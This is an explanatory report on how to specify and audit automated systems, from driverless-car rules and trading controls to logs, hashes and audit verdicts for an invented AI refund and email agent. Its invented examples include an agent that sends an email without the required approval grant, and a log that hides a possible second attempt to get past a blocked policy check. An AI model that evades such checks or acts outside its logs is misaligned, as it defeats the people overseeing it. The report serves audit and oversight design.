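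Behaviour can be tested earlier, in simulation, on a track and on the road. In workshops, members of the public tended to describe good driving as a set of behaviours. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding standard for lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

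All ten principles are based on the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, which the department places above the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The department argues for specifying behaviours on the grounds that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer overall. That is plausible but not guaranteed. Automated vehicles may fail in ways that people don't, as the department acknowledges, and principles based on good human driving could miss those failures. For evidence on outcomes, the department cites US research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025, but warns that one operator's results may not apply to others.

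Many respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence were concerned that "careful and competent" is too vague. The department's summary of the 80 responses, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that some wanted measurable safety parameters and a clearer allocation of responsibility. Others objected that the scheme relies too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, without enough independent scrutiny, and compared it unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and the regulation of medicines. Most respondents still wanted a detailed safety case, the vehicle's operational design domain, and evidence that the system can work safely within it.

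The department suggests that the principles could also help the Secretary of State decide, after a crash, whether a vehicle's driving met the standard and whether to impose a sanction. An investigator who uses them this way will need records detailed enough to show what the vehicle detected and did.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Britain expects much of the technical scrutiny to come from the United Nations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on common vehicle rules, voted for the first international regulation on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation has two parallel texts. One, numbered 185, is for countries that test and approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's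 approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Sources differ widely on when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it would be roughly one month after the vote. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the secretary of the UN working party responsible told the news agency AFP it would be January 2027.

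As of December 2026, the regulation is not yet in force and no manufacturer has to comply with it. The June vote, which most reports call the adoption, started the adoption process. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

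The regulation requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but it contains few hard tests. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reporting from the road than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to minutes reproduced in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle-regulation documents. Sidley also found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global version. One general duty is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which leaves open what counts as causing one.

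A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the invented motorway system, one strand might run as follows:

- **Claim:** the car does not keep driving in fog thicker than its domain allows.
- **Argument:** it estimates visibility continuously, and starts a safe stop when the estimate falls below 150 metres.
- **Evidence:** 4,000 simulated fog banks, 60 runs on a test track, and a study of how far the estimates differ from a roadside instrument.

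Authorities can question each part. They may ask whether the simulated fog resembles real fog, or demand a demonstration, an audit or more tests. This is more flexible than a fixed test and suits a technology whose failures nobody can list in advance. It also means the manufacturer writes most of the specification that a regulator will later use to judge its cars.

*In-service monitoring and reporting* is a check on the argument. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities, and then revise its assessment of the hazards. If cars repeatedly drive on through thick fog, the claim above is false, however good the track results were, but the authorities learn of this mainly from the manufacturer.

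The global text does not by itself change US rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that each country takes such a text through its own legislative or regulatory process and may decide not to adopt it. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into federal rules. At the time of Sidley's briefing in March, those rules included no general regulation of automated driving.

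California uses a simpler comparison, checking a driverless car's behaviour against the traffic code rather than anything the manufacturer wrote. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able since July 2026 to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice is not a fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permit, and it records the officer's account rather than the manufacturer's.

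### What the vehicle's recorder must keep

Many cars already carry an *event data recorder*. It typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), which was written to advise the British government. A collision with a cyclist may therefore leave no record. For this reason, the UN regulation requires a *data storage system for automated driving*, which has a wider purpose and records data in two ways.

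The recorder logs specified events and the time of each. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary of the UN guidance on these recorders, lists the driving feature switching on or off, exits from the operational design domain, and fallback responses (what the system does when it can no longer drive normally). Chen and Hynd add requests for a person to take over, detected collisions and severe faults. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, the recorder also saves a continuous stretch of data on the vehicle's movement and sensor readings. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the drafters moved the guidance into an annex of the regulation itself, so that recording became a condition of approval.

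A late correction to the draft, made in April 2026 and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed making camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. The specialist group on recorders had agreed to this.

Suppose the motorway car runs into a stationary lorry in fog, and its recorder holds these entries:

| Time | Recorded event | Question it bears on |
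|---|---|---|
| 18:02:10 | Driving feature switched on | Was the system or a person driving? |
| 18:31:44 | Exit from design domain: visibility | Did the system recognise its limit? |
| 18:31:45 | Request for the driver to take over | Did it warn the driver in time? |
| 18:31:55 | No response; fallback begins | Did it follow its stated procedure? |
| 18:32:07 | Collision detected | What happened just before impact? |

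The entries show that the system was still in control 23 seconds after it detected that it had left its domain. The investigator needs the specification as well as the log to judge whether this was a breach, because the answer depends on how long the manufacturer allowed for a handover and a safe stop. Chen and Hynd note that in Britain, a record that the system was driving would point to the *authorised self-driving entity*, the company answerable for the vehicle, as legally liable instead of the person on board.

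The images would not show the road at 18:31:44, when the system classified visibility as too low. The images around the collision run from 18:32:00 to 18:32:14. If the start of the fallback also counts as a trigger, as Chen and Hynd suggest it should, a second set begins at 18:31:48. To find out whether the fog was already thick at 18:31:20, the investigator would need another source, such as a traffic camera or a weather station.

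This affects the entry that matters most for the ninth British principle, the exit from the design domain. The system records an exit when it judges that conditions have changed. A car whose visibility sensor works poorly could drive through dense fog for ten minutes without logging an exit, and its record would look better than that of a car that detected the fog.

Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also requires recorded data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the manufacturer keeps the data in the car or elsewhere. In a car with manual controls, the display must also show when the driving feature switched on and off, although data-protection rules can restrict access to the exact times. The draft global text also requires protection against unauthorised access and manipulation, and requires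 manufacturers to supply the information needed to interpret the data. Neither provision specifies who else may see the data, and insurers have asked for ready access to incident data so that they can handle claims.

### Intended purpose and logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies a similar scheme to software in general, but its logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people remotely from their faces. The refund agent is not among them, so these rules do not require the retailer to keep a log. The rules also do not apply directly to self-driving cars, which the Act leaves largely to vehicle law.

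The Act's counterpart to the operational design domain is the *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use for which the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) intends the system, including the context and conditions of use. It covers what the provider says in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Because the sales material counts, a provider can't advertise a recruitment tool for every kind of job and later rely on a line in the manual that restricts it to warehouse work.

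Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow those instructions. An employer that bought the warehouse tool and used it to rank candidates for hospital jobs would breach that duty, even if the tool ranked them well. To prove the breach, an auditor would need a log showing which vacancy each ranking was for.

Three articles deal with such logs:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
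|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when building the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep those logs for at least six months, as far as they are under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep them for at least six months, as far as they are under its control |

Article 12 describes the purpose of the log more than its content. The logged events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists particular items only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For the recruitment tool, a provider could argue that logging start times and error codes is enough. An auditor could answer that nobody can monitor a ranking tool without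 seeing its rankings. The article's wording gives some support to both arguments.

The retention period leaves another gap. Logs must be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, but a candidate who learns a year later why she was rejected may find that the employer has deleted the log and believes it was entitled to. The duty is also limited to logs that a provider or deployer has "under its control". If a cloud company hosts the system and keeps the only copy, both may say that the duty did not cover that copy.

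None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. (For some medical software, the US regulator already approves planned changes in advance.)

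Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves out. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. It sets out common logging capabilities and an information model, which describes what an event record contains. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for prEN 18229-1, a draft standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standard could carry more legal weight, because once the European Commission lists a finished harmonised standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, systems built to it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An international standard carries this presumption only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it.

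### Limits, order records and clocks in algorithmic trading

Trading algorithms can lose large sums before a person can intervene, so financial regulators want limits that software enforces. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. They must also block orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. EU rules require firms to cap the value and volume of an order and the number of messages an algorithm sends, and to have a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once.

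A program can enforce such limits as easily as the refund agent's £200 ceiling. What the regulator leaves to the firm is the number.

The EU's record-keeping rules for high-frequency traders are also more exact than the AI Act's. Traders must keep time-sequenced records of every order they place, including those they cancel, for five years. Without the cancelled orders, an auditor could not tell that an algorithm had sent ten thousand orders and withdrawn all but three.

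Putting these records in sequence requires clocks that agree. EU rules that took effect in 2018 allowed a high-frequency trader's clock to differ from universal time by at most 100 microseconds, or millionths of a second. Even that leaves some doubt. Suppose a firm's log shows that it cancelled an order 150 microseconds before the exchange's log shows a trade. If each clock may be wrong by 100 microseconds in either direction, the true interval lies between

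150 − 200 = −50 and 150 + 200 = 350 microseconds

so the trade may in fact have come first. In the United States, brokers that report to the national audit trail of orders may be out by 50 milliseconds, which is 500 times as much. Two brokers' records can then leave the order of events uncertain when they are up to a tenth of a second apart. Article 12 of the AI Act sets no clock tolerance at all.

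Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, is the standard example of what happens when limits exist but nothing enforces them. The SEC described the events in an October 2013 order. Knight had written new code for its order-routing system, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers that needed it, and no written procedure required a second person to check. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg.

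Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, without retesting the old function. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders with no working count to stop it. Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

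In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

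Before trading began that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop the orders.

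## How is a specification fixed, and what happens when the system changes?

Suppose the refund agent paid out £240 on 14 March, and the retailer's insurance covers refunds that broke the agent's rules. The retailer produces a copy of the rules with a £200 limit. The insurer suspects that the limit was £250 in March and that somebody lowered it after the loss. For its claim to succeed, the retailer has to prove which version of the rules was in force that day. It may also have to prove which software was running, since a company can have different versions on different machines without knowing it, as Knight Capital did.

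### Proving which text applied

Most firms rely on version numbers, but someone can edit version 3 without changing the number. Stronger methods use a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Changing a single character in the document produces a different hash.

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature: the operator signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one | Who approved this exact text | When they approved it, since a signer can write any date |
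| Trusted timestamp: an outside service signs the hash together with the time | That the text existed by then | Whether anyone used it |
| Deposit: a lawyer, regulator or escrow company keeps a copy | What the text was, even if the operator loses its own copy | Whether the custodian is honest and careful |

Some designs for AI agents combine these methods. In AgentBound, Kaul and colleagues keep the owner's instructions as a signed, numbered document that an auditor can look up by its hash. The receipt for each action records the version and hash of the instructions that applied. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, proposes that an agent disclose a signed policy before it starts work and put the policy's hash on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties copy. Every later log entry would repeat the hash. Li offers this as a blueprint rather than a tested system.

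Signing and timestamping a policy doesn't show that it was in force. The retailer could sign and timestamp both a £200 policy and a £250 policy in January, then later produce whichever one suits it. It therefore also needs a register of when each policy took effect, fixed as firmly as the policies themselves.

### A commitment, step by step

The retailer may not want to publish its policy. If customers learned that nobody checks refunds under £40, some of them would ask for £39. A commitment lets the retailer fix the text now and reveal it later:

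1. The retailer writes the policy: "The agent may refund up to £200 on an order less than 30 days old."
2. A program picks a random value r, 32 bytes long.
3. The program joins r to the policy and computes the hash of the result, A = H(r ‖ policy), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "joined to".
4. The retailer publishes A somewhere with a reliable date. Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal.
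5. In the dispute, the retailer gives the insurer r and the policy. The insurer computes the hash again and compares it with A.

The random value stops outsiders from guessing the policy. Without it, a customer could try every combination of a whole-pound limit up to £1,000 and a period up to 365 days. A laptop can hash all 365,000 versions in about a second. The random value also needs a fixed length. Otherwise, an operator that had committed to "Never refund without a receipt" could claim that "Never" was part of the random value and that the policy was "refund without a receipt".

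If the hashes match, then when the retailer published A it had this exact text. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, except that a commitment is easy to copy and doesn't need guarding.

A match doesn't show that the agent followed the policy, or that the retailer made only one commitment. The retailer could have published three, for limits of £200, £250 and £300, and later opened only the one that suited it. A numbered public register makes this harder, provided each entry identifies the system and the date from which the policy applies.

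Publishing a commitment also does not force the operator to open it. The operator may have published a meaningless number, or may destroy the random value when the policy becomes embarrassing. Kroll and colleagues point out that an overseer would then know that the operator had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest assuming the worst about the missing text, much as US federal courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. That could be harsh on a careless but honest firm, because a lost backup, or a word processor that silently changes straight quotation marks to curly ones, can also make a commitment impossible to open.

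### Proving that a decision followed a secret rule

Opening a commitment reveals the rule, which can defeat the rule's purpose. A tax authority that disclosed how it picks returns to audit would teach people how to avoid an audit. Kroll and colleagues therefore add a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For each decision, the retailer would publish three commitments, A to the policy, B to the details of the order and C to the decision. It would then prove that it knows secret values for which

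A = H(r₁ ‖ policy), B = H(r₂ ‖ order), C = H(r₃ ‖ decision) and policy(order) = decision

Software turns these four statements into a large set of equations that the retailer's secret values solve. The proof is a string of numbers computed from those values, but it doesn't reveal them. Anyone can check the proof with a program, and a retailer without a solution to the equations has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.

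A customer whose refund claim fails could receive the values that open B and C and check that the retailer used the right order date, without ever seeing the policy. If her friend did get a refund, the two could compare their copies of A, and a match would mean that the retailer applied the same policy to both cases. This would let outsiders check for the "procedural regularity" that Kroll and colleagues want.

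If the order system holds the wrong date, the proof still passes, because it shows only that the calculation was correct for the details it was given. In the visa lottery, the State Department could also add invented applicants and give their places to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to prove this hasn't happened, and look to research on secure voting for methods.

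The lottery software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random numbers from one recorded starting value, the *seed*. The seed would combine several sources, such as a public ceremony and a number the department committed to before it saw the applications, so that officials couldn't try seeds until they liked the result.

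AI agents fit this scheme less well than a lottery does. Kroll and colleagues note that when a system learns its decision rule from data, the designer never writes the rule down and so cannot verify it in this way. Instead, someone has to choose properties the system should have, and the operator then proves that it has them. For the refund agent, the retailer could prove that each payment was within the committed limits, which takes only a couple of comparisons. This would establish compliance but not consistency, because the agent could pay one customer and refuse another with an identical claim, and both decisions would pass.

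### Consistent but unjust rules

A retailer could commit to a policy of refusing every refund in certain postcodes, apply it without exception and publish a valid proof of compliance each time. Keeping the policy secret would make this worse, because customers could not see what to object to.

Kroll and colleagues concede the point, but answer partly that a commitment preserves evidence. A court can order the operator to open its commitments, and the operator cannot have swapped a discriminatory rule for a neutral one in the meantime. An operator can also prove some things about the rule itself. For example, a lender's software could recompute every credit decision with the applicant's gender reversed and prove that the two results matched. Kroll and colleagues leave policymakers to define fairness, and also want people to be able to investigate it after the event.

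This is only a partial solution. A lending rule that ignores gender can still turn away more women than men if it marks down part-time workers. A court will order disclosure only if somebody is suspicious enough to sue, which is less likely when the rule is secret.

### What to version together

Many US jurisdictions require certification of voting software before an election, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used updated, uncertified versions because they wanted new features or bug fixes. AI agents change more often than voting machines, and many of the changes leave the specification untouched:

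| Change | Possible effect under the same refund rule |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The agent believes more customers who say a coat arrived torn |
| An engineer adds "keep regular customers happy" to the prompt | The agent approves more borderline claims |
| The order tool starts counting age from delivery, not purchase | An order placed 37 days ago and delivered 10 days later has an "age" of 27 days, so the agent pays |
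| The retailer adds a tool that issues vouchers | The agent gives a £300 voucher, which a rule about refunds does not forbid |

The change to the order tool is the easiest to miss because the rule still reads "less than 30 days old" and every logged age is under 30. An auditor needs the tool's description from that date to see that the meaning of the number had changed.

Zhao turns this into a test of the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented". To pass, the records of a run must identify the model, its tool descriptions, and controls such as approval gates, and each must match the version in force. Draft documentation guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only datasets and models. In September 2026, Zhao asked NIST to have developers document tool descriptions together with the model.

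The harness belongs on the list too. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, observes that publishing data outside a company may appear as a typed command in one harness, a tool call in another and a change of session state in a third. A rule that watches for the tool call could stop working when the operator switches harness. A full list for the refund agent might be:

```
policy:    refund rule v3, in force from 1 March
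model:     supplier's version of 20 February
prompt:    v12
tools:     refund v4, get_order v7, read_policy v2
controls:  refund limiter v2, manager-approval gate v5
harness:   v2.8
```

The retailer can hash the whole list and have the harness write the hash into every log entry. The model is the least reliable entry on the list, because a retailer that rents its model never sees the files and can record only the supplier's name for it. If the supplier changes the model but keeps the name, the list still appears to match. The retailer also has to decide what happens to a chat that begins under version 3 of the policy and ends under version 4.

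### Attestation of the running software

A hash in a log shows which software the operator says it ran. *Attestation* adds evidence from the machine itself. Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. When a program loads there, the processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that the chip protects. An auditor can then compare the signed hash with the approved version's hash.

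*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes using such evidence, or a zero-knowledge proof, to show that an agent calculated a drug dose with approved code. The design exists as a proof of concept. It also requires that, before an agent can release a software update, separate services sign statements that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approved the update with no comments outstanding, and that a scan found no serious security flaws.

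Attestation covers only what the processor measured. If the harness fetches its prompt from a database after it starts, someone can rewrite the prompt without changing the attested hash. The retailer's attestation also does not cover a model running on the supplier's computers. An auditor needs an attestation from every machine that can act. At Knight Capital, seven servers would have passed attestation, but the eighth still held Power Peg.

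A statement with a valid signature can still be false, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. A testing service can sign a wrong result, and a correct result can go out of date before the release. To reduce the second risk, Salfeld-Nebgen puts an expiry time on each statement.

### Approving changes in advance

A US maker of medical software must generally go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get specified future changes approved along with the product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

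The December 2024 edition of FDA's guidance recommended that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes and test criteria set in advance. The changes must stay within the product's intended use. The maker gives the plan a title and version number and submits a clean final copy, and FDA cites that version in its authorisation letter. In effect, a third party holds a reliably dated copy, which leaves little room to argue later about which plan applied.

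FDA illustrated the scheme with invented cases:

| Approved change | What the maker did next | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain an intensive-care monitor to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies | Retrained it and met both targets | No |
| The same monitor change | Found that the new model could also predict emergencies before they began, and wanted to advertise this | Yes |
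| Run skin-lesion software on phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Added two phones that met it | No |
| The same skin-lesion change | Wanted to use a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Retrain ventilator software for a particular group of patients | Retrained it, but tested it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan | Yes |

The ventilator case shows that a maker has to follow the approved method as well as make the approved change. Otherwise it could look for a test that its new model happened to pass.

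The monitor's targets also guard against gradual decline, because FDA's example compares each new version with the original device. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and an update may lose at most 2 percentage points. The rate then cannot fall below 88%, leaving sampling error aside. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, five updates could bring the rate down to 80%. Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, had a real update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy criteria as the original, and its makers also compared its results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version.

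A maker can skip a planned change without breaching the plan. But if it departs from the plan, the product generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Revising the plan usually needs fresh authorisation. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum took a similar position in August 2026, but noted that some countries may allow minor revisions without fresh authorisation.

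Plans can also allow different updates at different sites. In another version of the ventilator case, the maker follows the protocol and installs the retrained model only at certain sites. After an injury, an investigator would need to know which version that hospital had, which the approved plan alone would not show.

The retailer and its insurer could make a similar agreement. The retailer could accept routine model updates without asking the insurer, provided that each new version first handled 500 recorded chats without breaking the refund rule. A new payment tool would need the insurer's consent.

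Few makers of medical AI have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers could not identify what kept makers from using the plans.

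The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change at the first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider could try to list "improvements to accuracy", which would cover almost any retraining.

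## What must a record contain before an action can be checked?

Suppose the retailer has proved that version 3 of its refund rule, with the £200 limit, applied throughout March. It tells its insurer that the agent kept to the rule all month. To check this, the insurer needs the amount of every refund, the age of every order, and a way to confirm that the list of refunds is complete, any of which can be missing even from a log with thousands of entries.

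### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* when it fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict. For the retailer's claim, they might be:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund rule, version 3 |
| Actions and period | Every refund the agent paid from 1 to 31 March |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the harness), order dates (the order system), payments (the payment company) |
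| Decision rule | The claim fails if any refund broke either limit. It holds if every payment on the payment company's list matches a refund within both limits |

The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. If the payment company refuses to release its list, the auditor cannot check the claim, however precisely it is worded.

Zhao adapted this definition from *ISAE 3000 Revised*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The standard applies when an accountant checks a statement about something other than past financial results. Before accepting the work, the accountant must decide whether the criteria for judging the statement are suitable, whether readers of the report will be able to see those criteria, and whether the necessary evidence is likely to be obtainable. If the client restricts the work so tightly that the accountant expects to be unable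 to reach a conclusion, the accountant must normally turn the work down.

The accountants' test is stricter in one respect, because it requires criteria to be neutral as well as relevant, complete, reliable and understandable. Zhao's definition doesn't require neutrality, so an operator can make an auditable claim about a policy that it wrote to suit itself.

### The three verdicts

| Verdict | When the auditor gives it | Nearest accountant's conclusion |
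|---|---|---|
| Supported | Evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied | Unmodified |
| Contradicted | Authentic records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy | Qualified ("except for …") or adverse |
| Undecidable | In every other case, and the auditor names the missing record | Qualified, or no conclusion at all |

The match is only approximate, because accountants ask whether a statement is correct "in all material respects". One refund of £201 among 5,000 would contradict the retailer's claim, but an accountant might consider it too small to matter. Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality and sampling. A retailer that wants some tolerance has to state it in the claim, for example that at least 99.9% of refunds were within the limits.

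Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the agent paid 5,000 refunds in March and the claim is that all of them complied with the rules. One authentic record of a £260 refund contradicts the claim, even if the retailer has lost the other 4,999 records. To support the claim, the auditor needs the amount and order date of all 5,000 refunds and must also rule out any unlogged refunds. If one order date is missing, the auditor can't decide whether the claim is true, even if the other 4,999 refunds complied.

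A violation is harder to prove when it consists of something missing. A payment of £260 appears in the payment record, but the lack of a manager's approval for a refund shows up only as a missing entry in the list of approvals. The missing entry proves a violation only if the list is complete for the whole period in which a manager could have approved the refund.

### One claim about emails, in five evidence states

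Zhao illustrates the verdicts with the invented firm that states "a person approves every external email". The firm's auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant for each of these emails, which is a recorded permission from an authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email was sent.

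Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and a mail gateway that all external email must pass through logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent can email any address and that the firm set up an approval step. But it contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true.

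In state B, the server logged a person's approval of one email at 10:02:11, the agent logged sending it at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery a second later. The recipient and hash match in all three records, so this email complied. The claim about March still needs the same evidence for every other email.

In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March, after a user called Alvarez clicked to confirm it in the chat window. The gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for the email. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim.

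This result holds even though the firm says a person approved the email. The agent's interface recorded the click, but P-7 requires a grant from the server. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, also treats a confirmation in the agent's own interface as insufficient without a grant. So the auditable claim requires stronger proof for each email than the firm's original statement did, although it covers fewer emails. The verdict doesn't show that Alvarez objected to the email.

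In state D, the agent's log entry for another email lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so this email's status is undecidable, and Zhao considers reporting a violation an error. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

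In state E, the agent's log passes every check for later edits, but it lists three emails where the gateway lists four. Checks for edits cannot detect an entry that nobody wrote. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. That email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's record of which program connected, shows who sent it.

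The compliant email in state B shows how much depends on individual fields:

| If this were missing | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Time of the approval | Undecidable, as the person may have approved the email after it went out |
| Recipient in the grant | Undecidable, as the person may have approved a different recipient |
| Attachment hash at the gateway | Undecidable unless another independent record identifies the file, as the agent may have sent a different one |
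| Linking identifier | The auditor can try to match by recipient, hash and time, but may confuse two identical emails |
| Server log | Undecidable, as only the agent's log mentions the grant |
| Whole gateway log | The March claim loses its evidence that the agent sent no other emails |

The clocks also have to agree, as with trading records. The approval and the sending are only three seconds apart, so if the server's clock were five seconds slow, the approval would in fact have come after the email.

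Zhao constructed these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent. Zhao says a proper test would involve planting known violations in complete records, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### Five dimensions of auditability

The email case concerns whether particular actions followed a policy. Nian and colleagues, a group that includes Zhao, list five conditions that a system's records must meet before an auditor can also explain an action and identify who was responsible:

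| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the refund agent's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It records a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out a blocked first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Can the record show whether the action complied? | It lacks the order date |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the refund agent but not the agent that passed it the task |
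| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can edit it |

Each condition can fail while the others hold. In one example, a log shows that an agent looked up customer records and then sent an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person approved a reworded one. An auditor reading the log cannot tell whether this was an ordinary email or a second attempt to get past the check.

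Nian and colleagues also propose ways to measure the conditions. Two of them apply to action recoverability:

action coverage = relevant actions in the log ÷ relevant actions taken

record fidelity = the average share of necessary fields present, across the logged actions

Suppose the refund agent takes five relevant actions while refunding £150:

| Action | Necessary fields | Fields in the log | Share |
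|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Order number, order date, time | Order number, time | 2/3 |
| Read returns policy | Version, time | Both | 1 |
| Get manager's approval | – | Not logged | – |
| Pay refund | Order number, amount, confirmation number, time | All four | 1 |
| Reply to customer | Text, time | Time | 1/2 |

Action coverage is 4/5, or 80%. Record fidelity is (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) ÷ 4, or about 79%.

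Despite those scores, an auditor can use the log to check only one of the three rules. The log shows that the refund was under £200, but not whether the order was less than 30 days old or whether a manager approved the refund, if the retailer requires approval above £100. A third measure, the share of rules that can be checked from the record, is therefore only 33%.

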